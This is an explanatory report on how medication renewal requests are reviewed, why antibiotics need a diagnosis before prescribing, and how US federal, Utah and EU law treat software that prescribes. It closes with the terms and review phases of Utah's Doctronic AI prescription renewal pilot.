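# Clinician review of AI-handled medication requests and antibiotic prescribing

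## How medication requests are approved and what clinician review means

Patients can get a prescription drug only on the order of a prescriber. Prescribers are physicians and, within legal limits, some nurses, physician assistants and pharmacists. They issue many of these orders without a visit. In the United States, a prescription for an ordinary long-term drug expires after at most a year, and the patient or the pharmacy must then ask for a renewal, which is authorization to continue the same drug at the same dose. News reports often call this a refill. A primary care physician receives 10 to 25 such requests a day and spends about 30 minutes on them, according to *Leveraging and Improving Refill Protocols at Your Health System* (2022), which describes the system at Penn Medicine, a large academic medical center in Philadelphia.

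Clinics have for years given part of the work of handling medication requests to staff who follow written rules, and they later added software that checks those rules. In a few pilots, including one in Utah, software also compares the patient's request with their records and approves it before any clinician has looked at it. The effect of approving requests this way depends on what a clinician's review was adding, which differs between a blood-pressure tablet and an antibiotic.

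### From patient to pharmacy

*Scenario*, a task table from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), lists the steps in handling a renewal and who performs each one. The request arrives electronically from a pharmacy, or office staff take it down from a phone call or fax. The electronic prescribing system tries to match it to a patient. If the match fails, the request still enters the prescriber's task list, with the patient's details left blank.

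A member of the office staff makes the first real decision. That person confirms that the clinic sees this patient and checks the request against the clinic's protocol, a written list of conditions for approval without a physician. If the request meets the conditions, the staff member approves it and the system sends it to the pharmacy. Otherwise it goes to a physician or nurse practitioner, who looks up the last visit, laboratory results, current medications and insurance coverage, and then approves, declines or changes the drug. The pharmacist who dispenses it can still question the order, but usually doesn't have the clinic's chart.

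### Renewals, dose changes and first prescriptions

A renewal is the easiest request to judge because someone has already made the diagnosis and chosen the drug, and the patient has taken it without serious trouble. The remaining question is whether anything has changed, and most of that can be answered from a good record.

The patient's record is not enough to decide a request for a dose change. ACE inhibitors, a common class of blood-pressure drugs, can raise potassium in the blood, which at high levels disturbs the heartbeat. They can also reduce kidney function, which shows up as a rise in creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys clear. Heart-failure guidance summarized in *ACE inhibitors and ARBs* calls for a blood test 7 to 14 days after the first dose and after every increase, and treats a creatinine rise of up to 30% as acceptable. A directive for Ontario clinics from AFHTO, the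 province's association of family health teams, calls for a test within 14 days of a dose change, then every 6 to 12 months once the patient is stable. Because the result that would show the new dose is safe doesn't exist when the request comes in, someone has to order the test, read the result and act on it.

A first prescription, meaning one for a drug the patient is not already taking for the problem, also requires a diagnosis. The chart may contain nothing about the new complaint, so the prescriber relies on the patient's account and perhaps an examination, and may decide not to prescribe a drug. Antibiotic requests nearly always count as first prescriptions, even when the patient has taken the same antibiotic before, because a new infection needs a new diagnosis.

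Physicians do delegate these harder decisions, but on narrower terms. Virginia Mason Franciscan Health's *Collaborative Drug Therapy Agreement* (2023) allows clinic pharmacists in Washington State to start, modify and stop drugs and order laboratory tests. When pharmacists manage a specific disease, their patients are established ones referred by the health system's clinicians. The pharmacists work from an existing diagnosis and use their professional training to make the remaining decisions.

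### Refill protocols

Refill protocols began as an attempt to write down what physicians were already doing. A family physician writing for the American Academy of Family Physicians (AAFP) recalled spending more than an hour a day on refill requests when a longtime medical assistant started approving the routine ones and leaving a note. The assistant had worked out the physician's unwritten rules, so the physician reasoned that the rest of the staff could learn them if they were written down.

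Once a physician or a clinic's medical leadership has signed such a page as a standing order, nurses or pharmacists can approve the requests that satisfy it. Penn Medicine, which processes about 11 million refills a year, sorts the conditions into two groups. Temporal rules require a recent enough visit and up-to-date laboratory tests. Metric rules require measurements, such as the last potassium result or blood pressure, to be within an acceptable range. A request fails if it does not meet every rule.

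The rules have to be specific to the drug. Beta-blockers, another class of blood-pressure drugs, can slow the heart but do not raise potassium, so their protocol needs a different measurement from the ACE inhibitor protocol. Sometimes the rules also depend on why the drug is prescribed. Penn's neurologists do not usually check blood levels of carbamazepine when they prescribe it for seizures, but its psychiatrists do when they prescribe it for bipolar disorder, so the committee in charge wrote a condition that applies only in certain departments.

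Over five years, Penn increased its number of protocols from 6 to 83, and the share of refill requests they covered rose from 49% to 82%. Of all requests, 58% now have a protocol and pass it, 24% have one and fail, and 18% have none. A nurse may approve requests that pass with a physician's co-signature. If a request fails only because a visit or test is overdue, a nurse or medical assistant prepares the order or books the appointment before sending the request to the physician. Requests that involve an abnormal result or a drug without a protocol go straight to the physician.

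### A worked example

*Medication Refill Standing Order* (2011), from the University of California, San Francisco, sets out when nurses and pharmacists there could renew lisinopril, an ACE inhibitor that many people take for years. The patient must have followed the plan from the last visit or have seen a primary care or hospital physician within 12 months. Emergency, urgent care and electronic visits do not count as primary care. The record must also show that potassium, creatinine and blood pressure were measured within the year and after any change of dose. The same requirement applies to sodium if the tablet also contains a diuretic. Six invented patients show how these rules apply to requests.

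| Situation on the day of the request | What happens |
|---|---|
| Visit, blood pressure and blood tests all five months ago; same dose | Nurse or pharmacist approves up to seven months' supply, to the date when the yearly visit falls due |
| Last visit 14 months ago | Nurse or pharmacist approves up to three months' supply and tells the patient to book a visit |
| Visit four months ago, but last potassium test 15 months ago | Nurse or pharmacist may approve a supply to cover the wait, and orders the test |
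| Everything up to date, but the patient reports a persistent dry cough, a known side effect | Physician decides |
| Everything up to date, but the request is for 20 mg and the record shows 10 mg | Nurse or pharmacist contacts the patient; a change of dose goes to the physician |
| Everything up to date, but the last potassium result was high | The order sets no numerical limit, so the nurse or pharmacist must notice and refer; under a metric rule like Penn's, the request fails and the physician decides |

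A patient who is overdue for a visit or test can still receive a temporary supply, since outright refusal would leave someone with high blood pressure untreated because of a missed appointment. But temporary supplies can become permanent. Northern Light Health's *Embedded Refills Flash Flyer* (2023), a staff guide from a health system in Maine, limits that risk by allowing a single "courtesy refill". If the patient asks again and is still overdue, the request fails.

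The UCSF order also lists drugs that nurses and pharmacists may not renew under it. These include controlled substances (drugs legally restricted because of their potential for abuse), oral steroids, cancer chemotherapy, antidepressants, antipsychotics and antibiotics. A separate order covers preventive antibiotics before dental work for patients with replacement joints.

### What evaluations have found

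The best-designed evaluation here is sobering about how physicians use the results of such checks. *Implementation of an Integrated, Clinical Decision Support Tool* (Matulis, Greenwood and colleagues, 2025) studied a display that two groups of Mayo Clinic practices added to requests to renew blood-pressure medication in the summer of 2022. Physicians had previously seen only the request. The display added green and red marks showing whether the patient had a blood-pressure reading from the past 24 months and the relevant laboratory results from the past 12. The study compared the change in blood-pressure control at these practices with the change at other Mayo practices without the display.

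Of 19,968 requests, 46% met every condition, but clinicians approved 90% of all requests. Even if they approved every request that met the conditions, they must have approved at least 81% of the requests that failed at least one. The share of patients with blood pressure below 140/90 changed by 0.07 percentage points relative to the comparison practices (95% confidence interval −4.0 to 4.1), so the data are about equally consistent with a modest benefit and a modest harm.

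That does not prove the approvals were careless. An overdue test is often a reason to renew the drug and order the test, and a count of approvals cannot distinguish this from approval without review. Other campaigns to improve blood pressure were also running at all the practices. But Matulis and colleagues suspect that overloaded inboxes left little time for review. Some physicians had also worried that a red mark made them responsible for the missing item, and the project team told them that the display was for their awareness only, which makes such a warning easy to ignore.

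Physicians in Finland have described the same pressure. Twelve took part in the study *How Physicians Renew Electronic Prescriptions in Primary Care*, some observed at work and others in group discussions. They saw renewing a prescription as both a treatment decision and a technical task, and said it became more technical when they had many requests and limited time.

Reviewers with more time can find things worth changing. In *Prescription Renewal Request Reviews by Student Pharmacists in a Family Medicine Clinic* (Prudencio and Kim, 2021), 35 students reviewed renewal requests before the physician did and made 184 recommendations, of which physicians accepted 128 (70%). At MedStar Health, a US health system, nurse practitioners working remotely took over most renewals. In *Inbox message prioritization and management approaches in primary care*, one physician there credits them with noticing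 that a patient had not come in for a year and a half, or that the last blood pressure was poorly controlled. None of this evidence, including Penn's request counts, measures whether patients ended up healthier. Penn's saving of 15 to 30 minutes per physician per day is an estimate from typical volumes.

### Forms of clinician review

Review before issue means that a clinician must approve each prescription before it goes to the pharmacy. Only this arrangement can stop a wrong drug from reaching the patient, which matters most when the first dose can cause harm, as in a severe allergy. Review takes time (the UCSF order allows 24 to 48 hours for a request), and its reliability depends on the reviewer's attention, which there is some reason to doubt given the Mayo figures. The clinician doesn't have to be a physician. A nurse's approval of lisinopril under a standing order also counts, even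 though the physician never sees the request.

Northern Light's system uses review after issue. Software compares the request with the protocol and recommends an action. If the request meets the protocol, a member of a central refill team sends the order to the pharmacy, where it is active at once, and a copy goes to the physician for co-signature. A physician who spots a mistake two days later can cancel the order and call the patient. This is a reasonable safeguard for a tablet taken for months, but it is less protective for a five-day course of antibiotics, because nearly half the treatment is over by then.

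In sampled review after issue, a clinician checks only some of the prescriptions, after they have been issued. This is better for measuring how well a system performs than for protecting individual patients. If reviewers check a random 10% of prescriptions, they never see about 90% of the wrong ones. Small samples can also miss rare errors altogether. If a share p of prescriptions is wrong and reviewers check n at random, the chance that the sample contains at least one error is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With one error in 200 prescriptions, a sample of 100 has a 39% chance of containing an error, and reaching 95% takes a sample of about 600. The reviewer must also recognize the error when it is in the sample.

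The remaining arrangement is review only on escalation, in which the clinician sees a request only if a rule requires it or the software's output is uncertain. This reserves the physician's time for hard cases, but nobody reviews a hard case that the software wrongly classifies as easy. Missing data can cause either an unnecessary review or a missed one. Northern Light's software cannot read scanned laboratory reports, so a patient whose acceptable test result is in a scanned report fails the protocol and a person has to review the request, which is inconvenient but safe. The same software detects pregnancy from the patient's list of current problems. If the pregnancy isn't recorded there, no warning appears, and a request for lisinopril, which can injure a fetus, could pass the protocol. Triage software also raises the problem of where to set the threshold for escalation.

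### Why antibiotics are different

Antibiotics kill bacteria or stop them from multiplying. They don't work against viruses, which cause colds and most cases of acute bronchitis. In any large population of bacteria, a few may carry a genetic change that lets them survive a particular antibiotic. Treatment kills the others, and the survivors multiply. They can then spread to other people and pass the protective genes to other bacteria. This is called antibiotic resistance, and it develops in the bacteria, not in the patient. Gavi's *Common bacterial infections becoming increasingly untreatable, WHO warns* explains that unnecessary or inappropriate antibiotic use makes resistance more likely.

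Taking lisinopril unnecessarily puts only the patient at risk, but taking an antibiotic unnecessarily also harms other people who later catch an infection that the drug no longer cures. A protocol modeled on the one for lisinopril would miss this harm because its rules cover only the patient's safety. A patient with a cold may pass these checks, with no allergy, healthy kidneys and no conflicting drugs, and be pleased with the prescription without needing it. Antibiotic stewardship aims to prevent this harm. CDC, the US public health agency, describes it as work to limit antibiotics to cases where they clearly help the patient. In practice, it also means prescribing the narrowest suitable drug for the shortest suitable time.

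About one in six laboratory-confirmed infections was resistant to antibiotics in 2023, according to the World Health Organization's (WHO) *Global antibiotic resistance surveillance report 2025*. The figure is a median across 93 combinations of infection, bacterium and drug, and the report draws on more than 23 million infections in 104 countries. Resistance was higher in urinary tract infections, at about one in three, and ranged by region from one in 11 in the Western Pacific to almost one in three in South-East Asia and the Eastern Mediterranean. Between 2018 and 2023, resistance rose in 40% of the combinations that WHO tracked over time, with relative increases of 5% to 15% a year. Countries with limited surveillance tend to send data from hospitals that treat the sickest patients, which may inflate their rates. Only 7 of the 35 countries in the Americas reported data.

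U.S. pharmacies dispensed 255.9 million courses of oral antibiotics to outpatients in 2024, or 752 per 1,000 people, according to CDC's *Outpatient Antibiotic Prescriptions*. State rates ranged from 464 per 1,000 in Oregon to 1,216 in West Virginia. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants wrote 103.1 million of the prescriptions, and primary care physicians wrote 68.9 million. CDC's yearly summary reports that the national rate fell 1% from 2023, but CDC had published the same rate of 752 for that year, so it is safer to treat the rate as flat.

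CDC considers at least 28% of outpatient antibiotic prescriptions unnecessary, meaning mainly that the diagnosis did not call for an antibiotic. Prescriptions for the wrong drug, dose or duration are additional to that share. The estimate is based on visits from 2010 to 2015, but CDC was still using it in *Improve Outpatient Antibiotic Use* in February 2026. Laboratory Equipment, a trade publication, reports a similar result from newer research, which found that one in four prescriptions from 2017 to 2021 went to patients with conditions that antibiotics cannot treat. If the 28% still held in 2024, about 72 million courses that year would have been unnecessary, most of them prescribed by clinicians who had at least some chance to refuse.

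## What United States law says about software that prescribes

U.S. states license the people who may prescribe, while the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. The federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act allows a pharmacy to dispense a prescription drug only on the order of a practitioner "licensed by law" to administer it, and state law determines who that is.

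This division caused little trouble while people made the decisions and devices supplied information. Software that approves a prescription renewal before a clinician reviews it does the work of a licensed person, but it is also a product that a company builds and sells. Medical licensing is designed for people who have attended medical school and passed examinations, while device regulation works best for products with one narrow use.

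### Medical practice or medical device

KSL, a Utah news outlet, reports that Doctronic, the company in Utah's first pilot of AI prescription renewals, considers its software part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. Reason's *The FDA's Hands-Off Approach to Medical AI Is a Win* (2026) explains FDA's inaction the same way, saying that the agency largely leaves the practice of medicine alone, so Doctronic is free to operate. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* also supports this reading, since it describes renewals as routine, guideline-based "administrative work". If that is right, the software is more like a medical assistant following a refill protocol than a medical device such as an X-ray machine.

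Others think the software is a device that FDA has not authorized. Bressman (2026), in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, concludes that the software meets the definition of a device in FDA's guidance. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group that wants Utah to suspend the program, quotes a *New England Journal of Medicine* article that concluded the chatbot "should probably be considered a device".

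The device reading fits the law better, at least for software that acts alone. A state's power over who practices medicine does not remove FDA's power over the tools they use. Surgeons need a state license, for example, but their instruments are still devices. It is also hard to call software administrative when it must judge whether a patient whose health has changed should keep taking a drug. But device status would not by itself make the pilot unlawful in practice, because FDA has policies of not enforcing device requirements for some software. Bressman describes the legal picture as "at minimum, unsettled".

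### FDA's test for decision-support software

Congress narrowed FDA's authority in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, which removed some clinical decision-support software from the legal definition of a device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance dated January 29, sets out how the agency reads that exemption. The guidance does not bind FDA or anyone else, but it is the best indication of how the agency would treat a product. To escape regulation as a device, software must meet four conditions:

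- It does not analyze medical images, or signals and patterns from equipment such as heart monitors and laboratory analyzers.
- It displays or analyzes medical information, such as symptoms, diagnoses, test results and clinical guidelines.
- It supports a health care professional, or gives one recommendations, about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It enables that professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that the professional does not rely primarily on the software.

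A renewal system that reads medication lists and laboratory results can meet the conditions on its inputs. Under the guidance, a potassium value already in the patient's record is medical information, but software that calculates the value from a laboratory instrument's signal is a device.

The system has difficulty qualifying for the exemption when it sends an approved prescription straight to a pharmacy. FDA's explanation, transcribed in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), limits the exemption to software that informs a professional's judgment without replacing or directing it. Software that issues a specific treatment directive or makes recommendations to patients does not qualify. Akin Gump's *States Confront Oversight of Medical Chatbots While FDA Stands Down* likewise describes the exemption as covering only certain software that professionals use.

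A company has only a weak argument that pharmacists are the professionals who see the software's output, although they receive every prescription and FDA's definition of a health care professional includes them. A pharmacist receives an order to fill rather than options to consider, and usually does not have the patient's chart. Physician review after a prescription is issued has a similar defect, because the treatment decision has already taken effect.

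The same software is more likely to qualify for the exemption if a physician must approve each prescription before it is issued. FDA recommends that the developer explain in plain language how it built and tested the software, and that the output show relevant patient facts and any missing data. The reviewer also needs enough time. FDA excludes software for urgent decisions from the exemption because a hurried professional is unlikely to check the basis for a suggestion and more likely to accept it, a tendency called automation bias.

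The current guidance is more lenient than the 2022 version about software that offers a single recommendation. Critics of the earlier version, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, had argued that FDA was imposing conditions that were not in the statute. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that FDA now uses "enforcement discretion" when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the remaining conditions. In these cases, the agency does not intend to enforce device requirements, although the law may still apply. One of FDA's examples is software that recommends a particular antibiotic to a professional based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics.

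Applied to four arrangements, the guidance gives these likely results:

| Arrangement | Likely treatment by FDA |
|---|---|
| Software shows a nurse how the record compares with a refill protocol, and the nurse decides | Not a device, if the nurse can see and check the basis |
| Software recommends one antibiotic for a physician to consider, and no other option is clinically appropriate | Enforcement discretion, if the physician can check the basis |
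| Software sends a renewal to the pharmacy, and a physician reviews it afterward | Device, because it acts on its own treatment decision |
| Software analyzes photographs of a patient's skin and proposes an acne drug to a physician | Device, because it analyzes medical images |

A change in the clinic's procedure can therefore change the software's legal status without any change to its code. None of the four conditions separately addresses the danger of the drug, so the same analysis applies to an unnecessary antibiotic and a routine blood-pressure tablet. The test also depends on what the software is intended to make possible, so a product can qualify because it displays its reasoning clearly, even if physicians with crowded inboxes approve nearly everything, as the Mayo Clinic figures suggest they may.

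### FDA's statement on chatbots

An FDA spokesperson said in 2026 that the agency had not authorized any AI chatbots, KSL reports. The spokesperson added that the agency was "committed to encouraging medical innovation" while keeping safety central. PYMNTS's *States Move to License AI Doctors as the FDA Steps Back*, citing the Associated Press, describes the agency's plan for AI prescribing tools as hands-off for now. Doctronic's executives would not say whether they had sought the FDA's permission.

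Bressman's statement in April that FDA had yet to authorize a single generative AI model needs some qualification, because FDA had already cleared an app that holds conversations with patients. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* reports that the agency cleared UpDoc, an insulin app for people with type 2 diabetes, in December 2025, and that the company announced it only in late June, after Bressman's statement. The company describes the app as the first FDA-cleared medical software with a patient-facing large language model, the kind of AI that produces text in chatbots.

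UpDoc's design limits what the language model can decide. According to FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, a clinician chooses the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood-glucose targets and the formula for adjusting the dose. The patient then reports glucose readings, meals and symptoms by voice or text, and the software calculates instructions from the clinician's settings. According to Steptoe, the language model handles the conversation, while a fixed algorithm sets the dose.

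The company did not have to run a clinical trial. It used a route called 510(k), in which a manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to a device already on the market. Here, that device was an earlier insulin-dosing system called d-Nav. FDA's summary lists clinical studies as not applicable and relies on usability testing and software documentation. The company may later make certain changes that FDA approved in advance, such as adding languages or newly approved insulins, but the dosing rules must remain deterministic, meaning the same inputs always produce the same dose.

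FDA's statement and the UpDoc clearance are compatible if "AI chatbot" means a system whose language model makes the medical decision. The clearance shows that a company can get FDA clearance for software that talks to patients and uses fixed rules to carry out a clinician's plan, but not that FDA would clear software that decides on its own whether a patient should continue a drug or start a new one.

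### Utah's waiver law

State licensing law was the obstacle that Utah could remove by itself. In 2024, the Utah Legislature passed Senate Bill 149, which created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and allowed it to relax rules temporarily for companies that test AI. The office does this through regulatory mitigation agreements, contracts under which the state conditionally suspends enforcement of named rules for one company's test. Before the office turned to prescriptions, it used these agreements for ElizaChat, a mental-health app that schools can offer teenagers, and Dentacor, which helps diagnose dental conditions, according to JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process*.

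The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can grant a waiver only if the head of the agency that regulates the industry joins the agreement, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. For prescriptions, that agency is the Division of Professional Licensing. The law requires consultation with relevant agencies about an agreement's terms but does not mention the professional boards that advise on medical practice, and Utah's medical board learned of the Doctronic pilot from the news.

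The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024), as amended, sets the conditions for a test. A company must show that it has the expertise and money to run the test, a plan to monitor risks, and a possible consumer benefit large enough to outweigh those risks. The scale of the test must suit its risks. The office must audit the company regularly and may end the agreement at any time for any reason. An agreement lasts up to 12 months, and the office may extend it twice, by 12 months each time.

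The Utah Legislature's *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy Amendments* (2026), in effect since May 6, removed the limit of one extension per company. The amendments also expressly require a company to obey every legal requirement that its agreement does not waive or modify. Doctronic signed its agreement in January, before these changes.

The program's legal basis is temporary. According to National Law Review, the legislature has postponed the Act's repeal from May 2025 to July 1, 2027. The 2026 amendments did not change that date. An agreement announced in October 2026 could therefore outlast that legal basis unless the legislature acts again.

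### What the waivers suspend

Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes the three agreements that Utah announced in October. In each, the state's licensing division agreed not to enforce specified provisions on "unlawful" and "unprofessional" conduct against the company and certain clinicians who work with it. For August AI, which renews prescriptions, the provisions come from the pharmacy, nursing, medical, osteopathic and telehealth statutes and rules. For Nolla Health, which prescribes acne treatments, they come from the pharmacy, medical and osteopathic statutes and rules. For Expect Fitness, which plans pelvic-floor exercises, they include sections 58-67-501 and 58-67-502 of the Medical Practice Act.

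This relief is narrower than a license because the state promises only not to punish a company for the service described in the agreement, and it can still act against any conduct outside those terms. Federal law still applies in full, including FDA's authority over devices and the requirement that a licensed practitioner order a prescription drug.

The prescription requirement may be the harder of the two for the pilots to meet. A promise not to enforce state licensing rules does not clearly make software a practitioner "licensed by law". Nolla Health's prescriptions carry the identification number of an overseeing prescriber, which at least links each order to a licensed person. But if that person sees an order only after it has gone to the pharmacy, or never sees it, a court would have to decide how much involvement federal law requires.

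Holland & Knight reports that the agreements do not shield the company or its clinicians from liability or change the professional standard of care, so patients can still sue them. Under the Act, the state is not responsible for damages that arise from a company's participation. Senate Bill 149 also made companies liable when they use AI in ways that violate consumer protection law without proper disclosure.

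An injured patient would still have to work out whom to sue and on what legal grounds. A malpractice claim depends on whether a clinician acted as a careful clinician would have, a standard that is hard to apply when no clinician examined the request. A product-liability claim depends on whether the software was defective, and one bad decision by a system that is usually right may be hard to call a defect. Mesko (2026), in *What Would It Take For AI To Prescribe Medications Without Human Supervision?*, names the developer, the institution that deploys the software and the uninvolved physician as possible defendants, and argues that it must be clear who is liable before such prescribing becomes widespread.

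### Laws that require a human

Ordinary licensing laws reserve prescribing for licensed professionals, so Utah needed a waiver. Most of the newer state laws on AI in health care address other problems. Manatt Health's *Health AI Policy Tracker* (2025) counted more than 250 bills in 47 states by October 11, 2025, of which 33 had become law.

Illinois has one of the most explicit requirements for human review, but it applies to psychotherapy. Since August 2025, the state has barred AI from making independent therapeutic decisions or producing treatment plans unless a licensed professional reviews and approves them. A similar rule for drugs would not allow a prescription to be issued before a clinician reviewed it. Since January 2026, California has barred developers and operators from implying that an AI tool holds a health care license. New Mexico's nursing board proposed a rule in 2025 that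 would let AI support a nurse's judgment but not replace it.

Federal law is stricter about controlled substances. Only an individual practitioner may prescribe them, and that practitioner must have state authority and, unless exempt, a registration from the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). Pharmacies may not refill prescriptions for the most restricted medical drugs, such as oxycodone, so the patient needs a new prescription each time. They may refill prescriptions for many less restricted drugs, including most common sedatives, up to five times within six months. Utah cannot waive any of these rules, and August AI's agreement covers only drugs that are not controlled.

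### Proposals to change the law

A bill in Congress, the Healthy Technology Act, would allow AI to qualify as a practitioner who can prescribe if the state involved has authorized it and FDA has approved, cleared or otherwise authorized the technology. Representative David Schweikert introduced the current version in January 2025. The bill's main attraction is that both regulators would have to agree, so neither could assume that the other was checking the software. Bressman takes the bill's existence as a sign that current law does not clearly permit AI prescribing. It was still in committee when he wrote in April 2026.

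The bill's weakness is that it depends on FDA's existing system for devices. As Bressman argues, that system suits a tool with one measurable task, such as reading a CT scan, better than a generative model that can interpret laboratory results, choose doses and counsel patients. This objection applies less to a product that only renews prescriptions from a short list of drugs, because FDA could measure its performance on that defined task, as it does for other software.

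Lawmakers in Iowa and Idaho have introduced bills to create state licenses for AI medical services, but KSL does not report that either state has enacted one. Many such bills follow a template from the Cicero Institute, a pro-AI think tank founded by Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale. Licensing has an advantage over Utah's waiver, which is a private agreement with one company and ends within three years. A license could set public standards that every company must meet, and a regulator could revoke it.

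Adam Meier, Cicero's director for health policy, attributes the opposition mainly to the economic fears of doctors and other health workers. Some opponents may well have that motive, but pointing to it doesn't rebut their argument that the evidence is too thin. Daniel Aaron of the University of Utah's law school warns that companies could take the technology "beyond the evidence" by expanding through states with different rules, and so damage public trust. A state license would not change FDA's authority over devices, so a licensed company could still be selling an unauthorized device.

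Bressman and his colleagues also want licensing, but with national standards. Physicians must meet common education and examination requirements before they practice, and a state board supervises them afterward. Bressman's group would adapt this system to clinical AI by testing the software's competence before deployment and monitoring it afterward. They draw a comparison with American medicine before the Flexner Report of 1910, which exposed wide differences in the quality of medical schools and led to uniform training. The case for licensing is strongest for software with many clinical functions, because a license can cover a range of competences and a regulator can extend or restrict it as evidence accumulates.

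It is less clear what the examination would contain and who would give it. Bressman does not consider board-style tests sufficient, because a model can answer the questions well and still invent facts, agree too readily with a patient or respond unpredictably in practice. He also sees no sign that FDA wants to become the central authority his plan needs. A physician's abilities usually change slowly, but a company can replace the model behind its service in a day, so a license would have to apply to a particular version or require a new assessment after each substantial change.

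### The European Union's oversight duty

The European Union's AI Act directly requires human oversight of high-risk AI, which includes medical device software that needs an outside safety assessment. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, recognize automation bias, override an output and stop the system. The article does not generally require a person to approve each decision, so it would not by itself forbid reviewing prescriptions after they are issued, and member states still decide who may prescribe. In the United States, by contrast, a professional's ability to review the output helps determine whether FDA regulates the software at all. The European requirement does not yet apply. An amending law that entered into force on July 27, 2026, postponed the high-risk rules to December 2, 2027, for systems with uses listed in the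 Act and to August 2, 2028, for AI in products under existing safety laws, including medical devices. The National Law Review reported the new dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

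## Utah's prescription renewal pilot with Doctronic

Doctronic runs a website where people can discuss their health with a chatbot for free or pay $39 for a video visit with a physician. In its pilot with Utah, the company's software decides whether patients should continue drugs that a clinician has already prescribed. *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, a Utah Department of Commerce news release of January 6, 2026, describes the pilot as the country's first state-approved program in which an AI system legally participates in such decisions.

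The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the pilot's terms. The published copy is headed "draft" but has signatures dated October 23 and 24, 2025, before the January announcement. The agreement requires Doctronic to follow its own proposal, attached as Schedule B, and to renew only the drugs listed in Schedule C.

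### From request to pharmacy

To renew a prescription for lisinopril, the blood-pressure drug, a patient opens Doctronic's website, confirms that she is in Utah, names the drug and chooses a pharmacy in the state. Doctronic must tell her that she is dealing with generative AI, how it will use her data and how to complain to the state, and she must acknowledge this before she continues. She then uploads an identity document and a selfie, which also makes it harder for one person to collect the same drug through several accounts. Healthesystems' *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Pilot* (2026) reported a $4 fee at this step in January.

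Next, she photographs the old label or the pill bottle. The software reads the drug, the dose and the patient's name, and checks that the name matches her verified identity. If it cannot read the label or the names do not match, the service ends the request and gives her an email address for technical support.

The software then looks up her history in Surescripts, a national network that holds prescription records. Doctronic co-founder Adam Oskowitz has said the database connects to about 95% of pharmacies, according to Healthesystems. If Surescripts shows a more recent prescription with a different dose or schedule, the request must go to a clinician licensed in Utah. For example, if a patient's old bottle is labeled 20 mg but her physician has since cut the dose to 10 mg, her request would go to a clinician.

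The chatbot then asks her how she takes the drug, what condition she takes it for, whether it is working, and whether she has had side effects or new symptoms. It also asks about her other drugs and supplements, her allergies, recent changes in her health, and whether she has had the necessary laboratory tests. Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program* adds that the software uses First Data Bank, a drug-information database, to screen for interactions, allergies and other reasons to avoid the drug.

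If the software finds no problem, it can authorize a 30-, 60- or 90-day supply at the same dose. It may not start a new drug or change a treatment plan. Schedule B provides for a limit on how many renewals a patient can have before seeing a clinician in person or by telehealth, but does not specify the number. The pharmacist receives a prescription that is marked as AI-generated and names a prescriber. The state agrees not to discipline the prescriber simply for being named on a software-authorized renewal, as long as the prescriber has had no direct contact with the patient.

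The main gap in this process is the lack of laboratory results. The refill protocols at Penn Medicine and UCSF rely on test results in the patient's chart. Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has received, but not her potassium level, so the software has to ask her about her tests. She may truthfully answer that she had them but not know that her potassium was high.

In its *Policy Memorandum* of May 6, 2026, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered closing this gap by requiring either access to the patient's health record or a free telehealth appointment before any renewal. It instead recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to accept one of these, let them decline both, and record their reasons. The office argued that a strict requirement would exclude many of the people the pilot might help most, since an estimated 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care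 provider. It also pointed out that pharmacists and telehealth companies already renew drugs without a full record.

The office acknowledged that the comparison with pharmacists has limits. A local pharmacist may know the patient, and an emergency physician can examine her. The office also conceded that past results matter most in managing long-term disease, which is what Doctronic's renewals are for.

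### Escalation rules and the three phases

Patients can ask for a physician at any point, and pharmacists can send any renewal back to one of Doctronic's physicians. The software must automatically escalate a request to a physician when it detects conflicting information, when the patient's condition suggests a complication from the drug, or when the case is more complex than "predetermined safety thresholds" allow. Schedule B does not define those thresholds, so an outsider cannot work out whether a particular patient's request would be escalated. A second language model reviews every conversation for quality and safety.

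The agreement reduces physician review in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | Physician review | What Doctronic measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy | Approval rate, agreement between software and physicians, successful transmission to pharmacies |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, after issue | The same, plus how often patients and pharmacists ask for a physician |
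| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month, after issue | The same, plus patient satisfaction and time from request to pharmacy |

Schedule B lists these measures but sets no passing threshold for any of them. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) adds that Doctronic must demonstrate "consistent safety" in phase one before phase two can start, so treating 250 patients is not enough. But officials will have to decide what counts as consistent safety after seeing the results. Setting a minimum agreement rate and a maximum rate of risky errors before the first patient would have made that decision easier to check.

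*Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in *JAMA Health Forum*, gives the first threshold as 250 patients, as the agreement does, but some early news reports gave it as 250 renewals in each class of drug. Schedule C sorts its drugs into nine classes, so the threshold in those reports would require 2,250 reviewed renewals before every class could move to the next phase.

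Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that Doctronic will check a 10% sample in phase two, but the agreement requires physicians to review every renewal in that phase. The director of the AI office can amend Schedule B in writing, so the rule may have changed. However, the state's April letter also describes clinician review soon after a prescription is issued and reserves random sampling for phase three, which makes a mix-up between phases two and three more likely.

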